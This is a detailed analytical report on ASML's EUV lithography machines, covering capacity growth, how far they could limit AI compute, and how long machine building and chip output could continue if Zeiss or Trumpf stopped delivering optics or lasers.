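
Over the three years, capacity would grow to about 2.25 times its initial level. The table leaves out High-NA machines and retirements. It also counts machines as soon as ASML delivers them, although a chipmaker needs four to six months to install and qualify one. Most machines delivered in late 2028 would therefore produce their first chips for sale in 2029.

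Annual output rises by 30 percent in 2027, but the number of installed machines grows by only 23 percent, because the new machines join a much larger stock. Zeiss and Trumpf have to keep expanding to maintain that rate. If deliveries levelled off at 110 a year, growth in installed machines would fall to 20 percent in 2029 and 16 percent in 2030. The dozen additional machines that ASML is considering for 2028 would raise growth that year from 24 to 27 percent.

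Upgrades are especially useful while optics are scarce because they get more wafers out of mirrors Zeiss has already delivered. In July, Fouquet said ASML offers upgrades for every version of its Low-NA machines and plans new ones for 2027 and 2028. Strong demand pushed ASML's service and upgrade sales in the second quarter of 2026 almost €300 million above its forecast.

### Why AI compute can grow faster

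The amount of AI compute that factories produce in a year depends on more than the number of exposures:

new AI compute = EUV exposures × AI's share of exposures × compute per exposure

AI's share of EUV machines could still grow. Patel expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, the chips for it would occupy 68 machines, or 23 percent of those in use at the start of the year. This estimate is rough, because it leaves out other countries and because many of the chips are older designs with fewer EUV layers. If the share doubled to 46 percent, factories could make twice as many AI chips without any new machines.

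Patel is more pessimistic and concludes that hardly any capacity is left to move from phones and personal computers to AI. Chipmakers have already moved much of it, and Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Patel's conclusion seems inconsistent with his own figures, because a company can be the largest customer and still use well under half of the capacity. The remaining phone and computer chips may be harder to displace, though, since their makers have contracts and can raise prices too.

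Better chip designs raise the compute per exposure. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors come from the same process generation, but Patel says Blackwell is about 20 times faster at running two large Chinese language models at 100 tokens, or word fragments, a second. Blackwell has two large chips and Hopper has one, so the gain per chip is closer to tenfold. The comparison favours Blackwell because its faster links between processors matter most at such speeds. Other tasks gain much less. Blackwell does plain arithmetic only two to three times as fast as Hopper, again before allowing for the second chip.

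Newer processes reduce the number of wafers each machine can finish, because they need more EUV exposures per wafer. A wafer needs 10 to 14 EUV layers at 5 nanometres and about 20 at 3 nanometres, so a machine that exposes the same number of layers finishes roughly 40 percent fewer wafers. DRAM makers are also adding EUV layers. High-NA machines could reverse part of this increase. Intel found that one High-NA exposure can replace three Low-NA exposures, as Malik reports. For such layers, a Low-NA machine that processes 230 wafers an hour would need three passes and finish about 77 wafers an hour, against 175 for a High-NA machine, so one High-NA machine can replace more than two Low-NA machines. However, its optics take Zeiss far more work, and ASML will deliver very few of these machines in 2026.

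Suppose EUV capacity grows by 31 percent a year, AI's share of that capacity doubles over three years, and compute per exposure doubles every two years. AI compute from new chips would then multiply by 1.31 × 1.26 × 1.41, or about 2.3, each year. The two doubling times are illustrative assumptions. Once AI's share stopped rising, the annual factor would fall to 1.85. Growth in AI compute can therefore exceed growth in EUV capacity by a wide margin for several years, but part of that margin comes from a one-time shift of capacity to AI.

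### Whether EUV or another input sets the limit

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029 because their production takes longer to expand than the other inputs. Packaging lines, power plants and data centres are simpler than EUV machines, and many companies can build them. The companies that make EUV machines and their components depend on a small number of highly specialised workers and on thousands of suppliers.

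Patel also argues that companies further down the supply chain discount the demand they are told about. Nvidia plans for a little less compute than an AI company needs, and Nvidia's suppliers plan for less again. The forecast that reaches a mirror maker may therefore be far too low. ASML's mistaken forecast for immersion machines in 2025 is a small example.

The AI companies' combined goals would require more compute than EUV machines could supply. According to Patel, OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to add 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade, Anthropic and Google probably need about as much each, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Together that is over 250 gigawatts a year, more than the 230 that all EUV machines could supply in 2030 if they made only AI chips. Altman's goal alone would take less than a quarter of that supply. These are ambitions rather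 than paid orders, and the companies may not raise the money for all of them.

ASML's October results strengthened Patel's case. Han Dieperink, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Aureus, told Reuters that "ASML itself is now the bottleneck", as KSL reports, but Aureus owns ASML shares and profits if others agree. The orders are better evidence, because ASML now demands down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels, which gives chipmakers less reason to order more machines than they need.

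But TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, and in October it kept its 2026 investment plans at $60 billion to $64 billion. Both companies could be right. TSMC may have reserved enough machines for its own plans, in which case the shortage would fall on customers that order later, such as Musk's proposed TeraFab chip factory. TSMC's plans may also be more cautious than those of the AI companies that buy its chips.

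Several other inputs are already scarce. Chipmakers lacked cleanroom space for new machines in 2026, which is one reason they bought so many upgrades. More space should become available in 2027 and 2028. DRAM is also scarce, and its prices have risen. In Patel's example, DRAM accounts for about three quarters of the wafers for a gigawatt but only about 40 percent of the EUV exposures. Memory makers therefore need a lot of factory space and other equipment for each EUV machine, so more EUV machines alone would not end the memory shortage.

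Shortages of power and finance could hold back demand for chips. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said the risks for ASML included the difficulty of financing AI projects and limits on data centres, such as the availability of power. In mid-October the cost of insuring against defaults by US technology companies reached a record high. If lenders became more cautious, AI companies would order fewer chips, and ASML might have more capacity than it could sell. But Patel thinks the United States can solve the power problem, because companies can install their own generators.

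Chipmakers could also avoid some EUV exposures. Dwarkesh Patel suggested making AI chips on older 7-nanometre lines, which can use DUV machines with multiple patterning, and thought this might provide another 50 or 100 gigawatts. Dylan Patel replied that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but that the older chips would be much less efficient. Each would have less computing power, so a model would have to run on more of them. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Older chips would therefore ease an EUV shortage but require much more power and equipment for the same computing, and they would suit small models better than large ones.

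For 2026 and 2027, cleanrooms and memory look like tighter limits than EUV machines. Patel's forecast for 2028 and 2029 is plausible if AI investment continues, because cleanrooms should be easier to get by then, while ASML still expects to fall short of demand. The forecast depends heavily on how many wafers each machine actually processes. If one gigawatt requires 1.4 machines instead of 3.4, the machines in place by the end of 2028 could supply 400 gigawatts a year, and EUV would be unlikely to limit AI compute this decade.

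Chipmakers and AI companies have the data that would settle the question, but publish little of it:

| What to measure | If EUV machines are the limit | If something else is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time between delivery and first production | As short as installation allows | Machines wait for cleanrooms or other equipment |
| Use of installed machines | Close to the maximum, with high demand for upgrades | Machines regularly stand idle |
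| Finished AI processors | Few in storage | Many wait for memory, packaging or power |
| Orders for 2028 and later | Customers keep them and pay the deposits | Customers postpone or cancel |

Data on exposures per machine and EUV layers per wafer would also help, because they would replace the most uncertain numbers in Patel's estimate. Finding out whether Zeiss, Trumpf or ASML holds up new machines would require looking inside ASML's factory in Veldhoven. If half-built machines there are waiting for mirrors, Zeiss is the limit, and if they are waiting for lasers, Trumpf is. If finished optics and lasers are waiting for a free assembly cabin, ASML is the limit and could build more machines without extra deliveries from either supplier.

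## If deliveries stopped: how long ASML could go on building machines

There is no public record of Zeiss or Trumpf halting deliveries to ASML for months. The nearest precedents are two fires that interrupted the supply of other parts, one at the electronics supplier Prodrive in December 2018 and one at ASML's own plant in Berlin in January 2022. ASML reported only a short delay after the first and expected no significant loss of output from the second, but both fires cut off far less supply than a complete stop at Zeiss or Trumpf would.

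### The fires at Prodrive and in Berlin

Prodrive, a Dutch company, makes electronic components and modules for ASML's machines. ASML (2018) reported that a fire had destroyed part of Prodrive's production capacity and some of its stock. ASML helped Prodrive restart and looked for replacements among its other suppliers. ASML still expected to ship every machine planned for the rest of 2018, presumably because those machines already had their electronics.

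In January, ASML (2019) reported that Prodrive had also lost the half-finished modules on its production line. A module took about a quarter to make, so Prodrive could not have replaced them before spring even if it had restarted the line at once. ASML expected the fire to lower its first-quarter sales by about €300 million. It planned to recover most of that in the second quarter and the rest in the second half of the year.

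Without the fire, ASML's forecast for the quarter would have been about €2.4 billion. The €300 million was an eighth of that, or about a week and a half of sales, although new modules took around 13 weeks to make. Prodrive's surviving stock, its undamaged production and ASML's other suppliers probably account for most of the difference. Some of ASML's sales, such as service, may also not have depended on Prodrive's modules. At the previous quarter's average machine price, the fire delayed about eight machines.

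First-quarter sales were €2.2 billion, slightly above the forecast, and ASML (2019) left its outlook for the year unchanged. It sold 43 new machines, down from 58 the quarter before. The fire explains only part of this drop, because chipmakers facing weak demand had also postponed some deliveries to the second half. Those postponements probably helped ASML catch up, since it had fewer urgent orders to fill that spring. Few of the delayed machines can have been EUV machines, because ASML shipped only 18 of those in all of 2018, according to company slides published by CapEdge (2019).

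ASML's Berlin plant makes wafer clamps and tables, mirror blocks and the chucks that hold the masks (ASML, 2022). An automatic cleaning system there caught fire one night in 2022, and about 200 square metres of one building burned, according to Data Center Dynamics. That was less than 1 percent of the plant's floor space, which the market research firm TrendForce put at 32,000 square metres in EMSNow's *Fire at ASML’s Berlin Plant May Impact EUV Optical Component Supply*.

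However, that small area included part of the production of wafer clamps for EUV machines. Four days after the fire, ASML (2022) had resumed making DUV components but was still working on a recovery plan for the clamps. It warned of possible effects on new EUV machines and on servicing installed ones. Twelve days after that, it no longer expected a significant effect on its 2022 output, and Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, credited staff in Berlin, Veldhoven and Wilton.

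That was a forecast, made 16 days after the fire. ASML's announcements don't include the number of clamps in stock or the length of the repairs, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from stock and how much from quick repairs and help from the other sites.

In both cases, some of the production survived and other people knew how to make the parts or repair the line. Zeiss and Trumpf would have much less outside help. A fire in the chamber where Zeiss measures High-NA mirrors would be especially serious, because Zeiss could not finish a mirror until it had repaired or rebuilt the chamber. According to Tom's Hardware, the chamber measures 5 by 10 metres and has more than 100,000 parts.

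### How long a stock of modules lasts

Suppose that deliveries of one module stop overnight and ASML keeps building at its usual pace until it runs out. It has B of these modules in stock, installs them in r machines a week, and needs c more weeks to finish a machine once the module is in. ASML then installs its last module after B/r weeks and finishes the last machine after t weeks:

t = B/r + c

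By then ASML has finished B + r × c machines since deliveries stopped, where B is the number of modules that were in stock and r × c is the number of machines that already had their modules.

ASML plans 65 Low-NA machines for 2026, so r is 1.25 a week. The stocks in the table and the two values of c are assumptions. The value of c would be 11 weeks if the module went in halfway through a 22-week build cycle, and 4 weeks if it went in near the end.

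| Module sets in stock | Last set installed | Last machine finished if c = 4 | Last machine finished if c = 11 | Machines finished if c = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at once | week 4 | week 11 | 14 |
| 10 | week 8 | week 12 | week 19 | 24 |
| 20 | week 16 | week 20 | week 27 | 34 |
| 40 | week 32 | week 36 | week 43 | 54 |

After installing its last module, ASML could still start more machines and assemble them up to the point where the missing module goes in. But it would have to leave them unfinished in its cleanroom cabins, which would soon fill up.

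A machine needs every module, so production can continue only as long as the shortest-lasting supply. Suppose both suppliers stopped when ASML had 20 sets of optics, each installed 11 weeks before a machine is finished, and 15 drive lasers, each installed four weeks before. ASML would have enough optics to keep finishing machines until week 27, but enough lasers only until week 16. It would finish its last machine in week 16 and have optics left for about 14 more, with some of those optics already in half-built machines.

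The same applies within a set of optics. Twenty sets of projection mirrors are enough for only 12 machines if there are just 12 illuminators. The optics also have to fit the model that ASML is building. The older NXE:3600D, which ASML is phasing out this year, needs its own version, and ASML is deliberately using up its stock. Dassen said in July that ASML would stop building the model when those optics ran out. Statementdog's transcript garbles the name of the part, but he almost certainly meant Zeiss's projection optics.

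### What stock ASML probably has

ASML publishes the value of its inventories but not the number of modules in them. *Financial statements US GAAP Q1 2026* (2026) put the value at €11.4 billion at the end of 2025 and €11.7 billion at the end of March 2026. These figures cover all products, so they include DUV lenses, half-built machines and spare parts.

A rough calculation turns the value into time:

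weeks of inventory = 52 × inventories / yearly cost of sales

ASML expects sales of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026 and a gross margin of 54 to 56 percent, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). At the midpoints, its cost of sales for the year would be €19.8 billion, so the inventories equal about 31 weeks of that cost. If the average part enters a machine halfway through a build cycle of about 20 weeks, it spends ten of the 31 weeks inside an unfinished machine and 21 weeks elsewhere. If EUV optics wait as long as the average part, ASML would have about 26 sets waiting for installation.

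The real number is probably lower. Spare parts for service can sit in warehouses for years, which raises the average. The inventories may also include machines that ASML has shipped but that buyers have not yet formally accepted. ASML also has little reason to stockpile finished optics, because demand exceeds its planned capacity and it can sell every additional machine. Optics would pile up only if ASML's own assembly or another part held up production.

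The shortage of lenses for immersion DUV machines in early 2026 also suggests that ASML keeps only a small stock of optics, since a large one would have covered the shortfall. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the January 2026 earnings call, listed the limited supply of immersion machines among the risks for that year. These lenses are not for EUV machines, but Zeiss supplies ASML with both kinds of optics.

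Based on these clues, a reasonable guess is that ASML has 5 to 15 weeks of EUV optics in stock. At 1.25 machines a week, that would be 6 to 19 sets. The actual number would be in ASML's warehouse records.

Zeiss has many more mirrors in production than in storage. If a Low-NA mirror takes six months to make, as assumed earlier for illustration, Zeiss has about 32 sets of mirrors in progress at the 2026 rate. ASML's advance payments of €1.19 billion equal 14 weeks of its 2025 purchases from Zeiss, so ASML may already have paid for some of these unfinished optics.

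The cause of the stop would determine whether the unfinished mirrors reached ASML. If Zeiss ran out of glass blanks, it could finish every mirror it had begun, and deliveries would continue for up to six months. Damage to the polishing or measuring machines would leave the mirrors unfinished, and a fire could destroy them, as at Prodrive. Under an export ban, Zeiss could complete the mirrors but not deliver them.

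Even less is public about Trumpf's inventory. Trumpf planned to start delivering a new generation of the laser in 2026, so ASML may hold two kinds that are not fully interchangeable. The older lasers might then be unusable in some new machines, though they could still serve as spares for installed ones.

It is also uncertain when each module enters the machine. In April 2019, ASML reported that the first optics for a new model, the NXE:3400C, had arrived at its factory. It expected the finished machine to be ready for customers in the second half of that year, at least ten weeks later. A new model needs extra testing, so this does not give a normal value for c, but it fits the assumption that the optics go in well before the machine is finished.

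ASML might be able to ship a machine before its drive laser is built. The laser stands apart from the machine, so ASML could in principle test new machines with a laser kept at its Veldhoven factory, while Trumpf sent each customer's laser directly to the chip factory. Chipmakers would then notice the shortage a few weeks later, but they could not use the machine until its laser arrived.

### What a faster build cycle changes

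The build cycle was about 22 weeks a few quarters before July 2026, and Dassen wants to cut it to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Part of the saving comes from shorter tests, which ASML believes will not reduce quality.

The number of machines under construction follows from the rate of production and the length T of the build cycle:

machines in progress = r × T

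| Low-NA machines a year | Build cycle | Machines in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 22 weeks | 27 or 28 |
| 65 | 16 weeks | 20 |
| 65 | 15 weeks | 19 |
| 110 | 16 weeks | 34 |

At the same yearly output, a 16-week cycle leaves seven or eight fewer machines in progress than a 22-week cycle, so ASML would have fewer to finish if Zeiss stopped delivering. If the optics still went in halfway through the cycle, c would fall from 11 weeks to eight, and ASML would finish its last machine three weeks sooner.

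While ASML shortens its production cycle, it finishes machines faster than it starts them, so it can ship seven or eight more without any additional optics. If deliveries then stopped, chipmakers would already have those machines in their factories instead of waiting for them to come out of Veldhoven. ASML's production would end sooner than with the longer cycle, but the total number of machines in the world would be the same.

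Higher output also shortens the time. At 110 machines a year, r is 2.1 a week, so a stock of 20 sets would last nine and a half weeks instead of 16. To keep a 16-week supply, ASML would have to hold more sets as output rose, at a time when customers want every set built into a machine.

ASML could also ship machines sooner by doing the final tests at the customer's factory, as it already does with some machines. The last machine would ship a few weeks earlier, but this would not increase the number of machines ASML could build.

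### New machines or working ones

ASML's Berlin announcement mentioned new machines and field service together because the same clamps can serve both. If installed machines also need the part, at a rate of s a week, the stock runs out sooner:

time until the stock runs out = B / (r + s)

How long ASML's stock of Zeiss collectors would last depends partly on installed machines, which regularly need new ones. Suppose ASML has 40 collectors and uses 1.25 a week in new machines. The stock would last 32 weeks if installed machines needed none, 16 weeks if they needed another 1.25 a week, and eight weeks if they needed 3.75 a week.

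ASML could instead keep a reserve for the installed machines. To supply them throughout a stop of D weeks, it has to hold back s × D collectors, which leaves

time for new machines = (B − s × D) / r

If ASML had 40 collectors, needed 1.25 a week and expected deliveries to stop for 26 weeks, it would hold about 32 in reserve. The remaining seven or eight would be enough to keep building new machines for only six weeks. If it expected a stop of 32 weeks or longer, it would have no collectors left for new machines.

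Supplying the working machines first usually makes sense. Suppose ASML has one collector and can use it either to keep an NXE:3600D running, at 160 wafers an hour, or to complete a new NXE:3800E, at 230. The collector would last 78 weeks in either machine, but the new machine would need another eight weeks in Veldhoven and 22 weeks of installation before it made its first chips for sale.

After a year, the older machine has run for 52 weeks and the new one for 22, so the older one has processed about 64 percent more wafers. The new machine catches up only after about 84 weeks, when the older one's collector has worn out. By the time its own collector wears out, the new machine has processed 44 percent more wafers than the older one.

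The better use of a scarce collector therefore depends on how long the stop lasts. If deliveries resume within a year and a half, ASML gets more chips out of the collector by keeping the older machine running. If they never resume, it should eventually put the remaining collectors into the fastest machines, new or already installed. A new machine also needs ten other Zeiss mirrors and a drive laser, so ASML can build one only while it still has those parts.

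ASML would have a financial reason to use collectors in new machines instead, because a new machine presumably brings in far more than a replacement collector. But the few chipmakers that buy new machines also own the installed ones, and a chipmaker is unlikely to accept idle machines in its factory so that ASML can ship a new one to a competitor. Service contracts may also require ASML to supply parts.

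ASML could make its stock last longer by repairing and reusing parts. In 2025 it reused 90 percent of the parts returned from customers and its own factory, though this average covers everything from cables to complete modules. The 26 decommissioned EUV machines could also supply some parts, but their mirrors are worn or belong to early models.

Projection mirrors and illuminators do not wear out in the same way, so installed machines should rarely need new ones. For these parts s is close to zero, and nearly the whole stock could go into new machines. Drive lasers fall in between, because a working machine may need a replacement amplifier or seed laser but not a whole new laser. If ASML took these parts from a complete laser in stock, it would have one fewer laser for new machines.

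### One supplier or both, sudden or announced

The cases in the next table all assume that ASML builds 65 machines a year and has 12 sets of optics and 16 drive lasers in stock. They also assume that ASML needs eight more weeks to finish a machine after installing the optics and four after installing the laser, and that machines already in use take nothing from the stock.

| Case | Last machine finished after deliveries end |
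|---|---|
| Zeiss stops without warning | 18 weeks |
| Trumpf stops without warning | 17 weeks |
| Both stop without warning | 17 weeks |
| Zeiss gives half a year's notice and delivers 10 percent more until then | 20 weeks |
| Zeiss stops after ASML has set aside one set in five for a year | 28 weeks |

If ASML lost both suppliers at once, production would stop when either supplier's modules ran out, no earlier than if it had lost only that supplier. Recovery could take longer, because ASML could not complete a machine until both had resumed deliveries.

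Half a year's notice would let ASML go on building machines for only about two weeks longer. If Zeiss raised deliveries by 10 percent, it would supply only three more sets of optics in those six months. The notice would be more useful to ASML as time to decide which customers get the last machines, order other parts in the right numbers and build up a reserve of collectors.

The length of the stop matters as much as the stock. A stop of D weeks delays about

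r × D − B

machines if ASML uses its whole stock. With 12 sets, a 13-week stop at Zeiss would delay four machines, a half-year stop about 20, and a full year's stop 53. The last figure is about 15 percent of the 365 or so EUV machines that should be installed by the end of 2026. Chipmakers would lose most of a year's growth, while the machines they already had kept working.

ASML would also find it harder to catch up than it did in 2019, after the Prodrive fire. If Zeiss could deliver 10 percent more than usual after a half-year stop, making up for the 20 missing machines would take about three years. ASML expected to catch up within the year then, but it had lost far less and demand was weak. Now it has almost sold out its production for 2027, and Zeiss has to expand just to meet the normal plan.

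For optics and lasers, either the stock or the build cycle can account for most of the remaining time. The two contribute equally when the stock, B, equals r × c, which is ten sets if c is eight weeks and r is 1.25 a week. With a larger stock, most of the remaining machines would be built from it, and with a smaller one, most would be machines that ASML was already assembling when deliveries stopped. For collectors, installed machines also draw on the stock, so the equal point rises to (r + s) × c, or 40 collectors if installed machines need 3.75 a week. ASML's decision about whom to supply first could then matter more than the stock or the build cycle.

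If the stock of optics lasts 5 to 15 weeks and c is 8 to 11 weeks, ASML could go on finishing machines for 13 to 26 weeks after a sudden stop at Zeiss. The most plausible range is therefore three to six months, in which ASML would finish 16 to 33 more machines. The range is probably similar for a stop at Trumpf, but there is even less evidence for it. Chipmakers need another four to six months to install and qualify each machine, so they could still be adding new EUV capacity seven months to a year after the last delivery of optics.

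That is enough time to repair a damaged building or settle a short dispute, but far too little to develop a replacement for the laser or the optics.

### What a larger stockpile would achieve

ASML could keep building machines for longer after a stop if it stored optics in advance, but this would reduce its current production. In the last case in the table, it sets aside 13 of the 65 sets that Zeiss delivers in a year. This allows ten more weeks of production after a stop, but ASML builds 13 fewer machines that year and postpones about €3.1 billion in sales at 2025 prices.

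The stockpile does not increase the total number of machines ASML can build. If ASML had used the 13 sets immediately, chipmakers would have had the machines up to a year earlier and would already be making chips with them. A set of optics therefore usually adds more to the supply of AI compute in a working machine than in a warehouse. The stockpile would help ASML itself during a stop by keeping its assembly staff busy and its income steadier. It could also be used to replace damaged optics in installed machines.

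Money alone would not remove this trade-off, because Zeiss's output limits how many optics anyone can store. If Zeiss could make more sets than ASML could assemble into machines, storing the surplus would not delay any machines.

It makes more sense to stockpile parts that are small, cheap and easy to make in larger numbers, because one missing part can hold up all the expensive modules around it. A shortage of Prodrive's electronics delayed €300 million in sales, and keeping a larger stock in a separate building would probably have cost much less. The seed lasers in Trumpf's drive laser are similar, because storing a year's supply would not use any mirrors needed for new machines.

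## Machines already installed: how long chip production would continue

If Zeiss or Trumpf suddenly stopped delivering, ASML would probably finish its last EUV machine within three to six months. How long chipmakers could keep making chips on their existing machines depends on how many they have, how quickly the parts wear out and who can repair them.

### How many EUV machines there are

ASML's annual results give the number of EUV machines it has sold each year since chipmakers began preparing for mass production.

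| Year | EUV machines sold | Total since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | 18 |
| 2019 | 26 | 44 |
| 2020 | 31 | 75 |
| 2021 | 42 | 117 |
| 2022 | 40 | 157 |
| 2023 | 53 | 210 |
| 2024 | 44 | 254 |
| 2025 | 48 | 302 |

The total fits ASML's April 2026 count of 340 machines, of which 314 were in use and 26 had been decommissioned. Most of the 38 machines missing from the table are ones ASML sold before 2018 or delivered in early 2026. Planned deliveries should bring the number in use to about 365 by the end of 2026.

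Most of these machines are fairly new. ASML sold 145 of the 302 in the table, nearly half, between 2023 and 2025. Lithography machines usually last for decades, and ASML says about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The share is slightly lower for EUV machines, at 92 percent, even though they are much newer, probably because the earliest models were too slow to be worth keeping.

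TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron own nearly all the installed EUV machines. TSMC said in 2020 that it had about half of those then in use, and it has remained ASML's largest customer. Most of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea. Once spare parts run out, a company can take parts from one of its machines to repair another, and a company with 150 machines has far more to choose from than a company with ten.

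### What wears out and who repairs it

The collector wears out faster than any other part Zeiss supplies because it sits beside the tin plasma. Hydrogen in the source turns much of the tin on the mirror into a gas that pumps can remove, but some damage remains. If a collector lasts 78 weeks, as assumed earlier, 365 machines need about 240 replacements a year. The 65 new Low-NA machines planned for 2026 need one each, so nearly four fifths of all collectors would go to machines already in use.

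The droplet generator has to produce about 1.6 trillion droplets in a year of continuous operation, which takes around 45 kilograms of tin. The tin leaves through a nozzle much narrower than a human hair, and a tiny particle can block the nozzle or send the droplets off course. Technicians have to refill the tin and replace worn generators. However, ASML makes critical modules of the generator, so a stop at Zeiss or Trumpf would not necessarily cut off the supply of replacements.

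The drive laser's power electronics and gas blowers can fail, and its mirrors and diamond windows slowly degrade. The illuminator and projection mirrors are better protected, because they are farther from the tin and work in a vacuum. Traces of water or carbon compounds can still contaminate their surfaces over the years.

| Part | Supplier | What goes wrong | How often a machine needs a new one |
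|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Zeiss | Tin makes it reflect less light | After well over a year |
| Droplet generator | ASML | The nozzle clogs or wears | Probably several times a year |
| Modules of the drive laser | Trumpf | Electronics, blowers or optics fail | Probably every few years |
| Wafer clamp and table | ASML | Contact with wafers wears the surface | Probably every few years |
| Illuminator and projection mirrors | Zeiss | Gases contaminate the surface | Rarely |

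Only the collector figure comes from a published source, and the others are rough guesses. ASML and its customers have exact records, which would greatly improve any forecast of how long the machines could run.

Some of ASML's engineers in the chip factories handle routine maintenance, while second-line engineers, such as those in Chandler, Arizona, help them with harder problems. Engineers also use AI to analyse machine data and replace parts before they fail. ASML keeps spare parts in warehouses near its customers so that several factories can share the same stock. It is also repairing more parts locally instead of shipping them back to Europe.

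ASML's oldest machines show how long such support can keep equipment running and what its limits are. ASML introduced the PAS 5500 in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still working. About ten years ago, ASML started a programme to keep them in use until at least 2035. Some suppliers no longer supported their parts, the electronics were obsolete and experienced engineers were retiring. ASML therefore redesigned critical circuit boards and reverse-engineered old components, but it still relies on its suppliers for mechanical and optical parts.

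ASML could probably do the same for much of the electronics in an EUV machine. Supplying a new collector would be far harder, because the company that knows how to make it would have stopped delivering.

### What ASML's service sales show

ASML sold €8.2 billion of service and upgrades in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. The company attributes the growth to more installed machines, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades of Low-NA machines. This work cost ASML about €4 billion, so roughly half of the revenue was gross profit.

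The €8.2 billion is a loose measure of how much EUV machines depend on ASML, because it also covers DUV machines, which are far more numerous. It also includes upgrades that make machines faster but aren't needed to keep them running. Some of the money is delayed payment for new machines. ASML brought many units of its newest model, the NXE:3800E, up to full speed only after delivery, which moved a substantial part of its EUV revenue from machine sales to service and upgrades.

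Even if all €8.2 billion had gone to the roughly 300 EUV machines in use, that would be about €27 million per machine, or 12 percent of the price of a new Low-NA machine. The true figure must be considerably lower.

A stopped machine would cost a chipmaker much more than that. Suppose a 3-nanometre wafer sells for $20,000, a commonly reported price, and needs 20 EUV exposures. A machine that makes 0.59 million exposures a year, the cautious estimate used earlier, provides enough for 29,500 such wafers, worth $590 million. Chipmakers would therefore pay very high prices for scarce spare parts and accept slow or awkward repairs that they would normally reject.

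### From a missing machine to a missing chip

A missed ASML delivery would take a long time to affect data centres, because several slow steps separate a new machine from a working AI server.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Installing and qualifying the machine | 4–6 months |
| Processing the first wafers | 3–6 months |
| Packaging and testing the chips | 1–2 months |
| Building servers and installing them in a data centre | 1–3 months |
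| Total | 9–17 months |

ASML gives six months as the upper limit for the wafers. The lower limit and the times for packaging and servers are estimates. Since ASML could also finish some machines after its last delivery of optics, a sudden stop at Zeiss would begin to reduce the supply of new AI servers only about one to two years later.

The delay is shorter when an installed machine breaks down, because the chipmaker has already qualified it. Even if every EUV machine stopped at once, the factory would keep finishing chips for weeks or months, because wafers that have passed their last EUV exposure can still go through the remaining steps. The shortage would reach data centres within about five to eleven months of the breakdown, unless chipmakers or server makers had chips in storage.

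These delays could make a stop look harmless at first, because AI companies would receive normal deliveries for a year even though a shortage was already certain. They would also have time to respond, for instance by reserving the remaining capacity for AI chips or using their existing processors more efficiently.

### Growth slows first, then upgrades stop

The first effect of a stop would be slower growth. If ASML delivered none of the 85 Low-NA machines planned for 2027, chipmakers would begin 2028 with about 365 machines instead of 450, or 19 percent fewer. They could still make as many chips as before. Total computing power in data centres would also continue to rise, because each year's new chips would join those already there, but more slowly than AI companies had planned.

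Upgrades could make up for some of the missing machines. The NXE:3800E processes 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than the NXE:3600D, because it has a stronger light source, faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler. If ASML brought 100 of the older machines up to that speed, they would process an extra 6,000 wafers an hour, which is about the output of 27 new machines.

The upgrades still possible would depend on which supplier had stopped. A brighter light source may need new laser modules, so a stop at Trumpf could end those upgrades once ASML had used up its stock of modules. ASML could still install faster stages and new software. A stop at Zeiss would block fewer upgrades, since most do not involve new mirrors. However, a brighter source may put more strain on the collector, so chipmakers might run their machines more slowly to make the collectors last longer.

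ASML would also have to choose between upgrades and repairs, because a laser amplifier that could make one machine faster could instead bring another back into service. If the upgrade adds 60 wafers an hour and the repair restores 160, the repair is the better use. ASML would therefore probably stop using scarce modules for upgrades well before the supply ran out.

### How quickly output would fall

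Output from installed machines would fall only after spare parts became scarce. For any part, the time until the spares run out is roughly

time until spares run out = S / (f × N)

where S is the number of spares, N is the number of machines and f is the share of machines that need the part each year. For collectors f is about two thirds, because each one lasts a year and a half. If ASML and its customers had one spare collector for every five machines, or 73 in all, these would last about 16 weeks.

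Production would then depend on whether machines can keep using worn collectors. A collector normally wears out gradually, reflecting less light until replacing it makes more sense than letting the machine slow down. The table compares two extremes. In one, every collector becomes useless after 78 weeks. In the other, each collector keeps working but loses 20 percent of its remaining reflectivity every 78 weeks. The 20 percent figure and an even spread of ages among the collectors in use are both assumptions.

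| Time after the last spare collector | Output if worn collectors are useless | Output if they keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 67% | 93% |
| 52 weeks | 33% | 86% |
| 78 weeks | 0% | 80% |
| 156 weeks | 0% | 64% |

The last column is probably more accurate for the first year or so. Chipmakers would rather run a machine slowly than leave it idle, and moving and swapping wafers takes no longer when there is less light. But tin settles unevenly on the mirror, and the uneven light could eventually reduce print quality. The output of usable chips would then fall faster than the table shows.

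With 16 weeks of spares, existing machines would produce about 10 percent less light after a year without deliveries from Zeiss, if worn collectors kept working. ASML would have completed another 16 to 33 machines by then, raising the number in use by 4 to 9 percent, so total output would still be close to its level before deliveries stopped. If worn collectors were useless, existing machines would have lost almost half their output after the same year. The usable life of a collector is therefore one of the most important unknowns.

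A substitute for the collector might also arrive sooner than one for the projection mirrors, because the collector does not form an image and its shape can be less exact. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOF coated full-size collectors for Cymer's early light sources. With ASML's help, an emergency supplier might deliver usable collectors within a year or two. These collectors would probably reflect less light or wear out sooner, but they could keep many machines running.

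#### Parts that fail outright

Modules of the drive laser behave differently from collectors, because a failed amplifier or seed laser can stop the machine completely. Once the spares are gone, the number of working machines after t years is approximately

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − f)ᵗ

where N₀ is the number working when the spares ran out. If 10 percent of machines a year need a module that nobody can supply, the number of working machines falls by about 10 percent a year. Engineers who could repair half of the failed modules would reduce the decline to about 5 percent.

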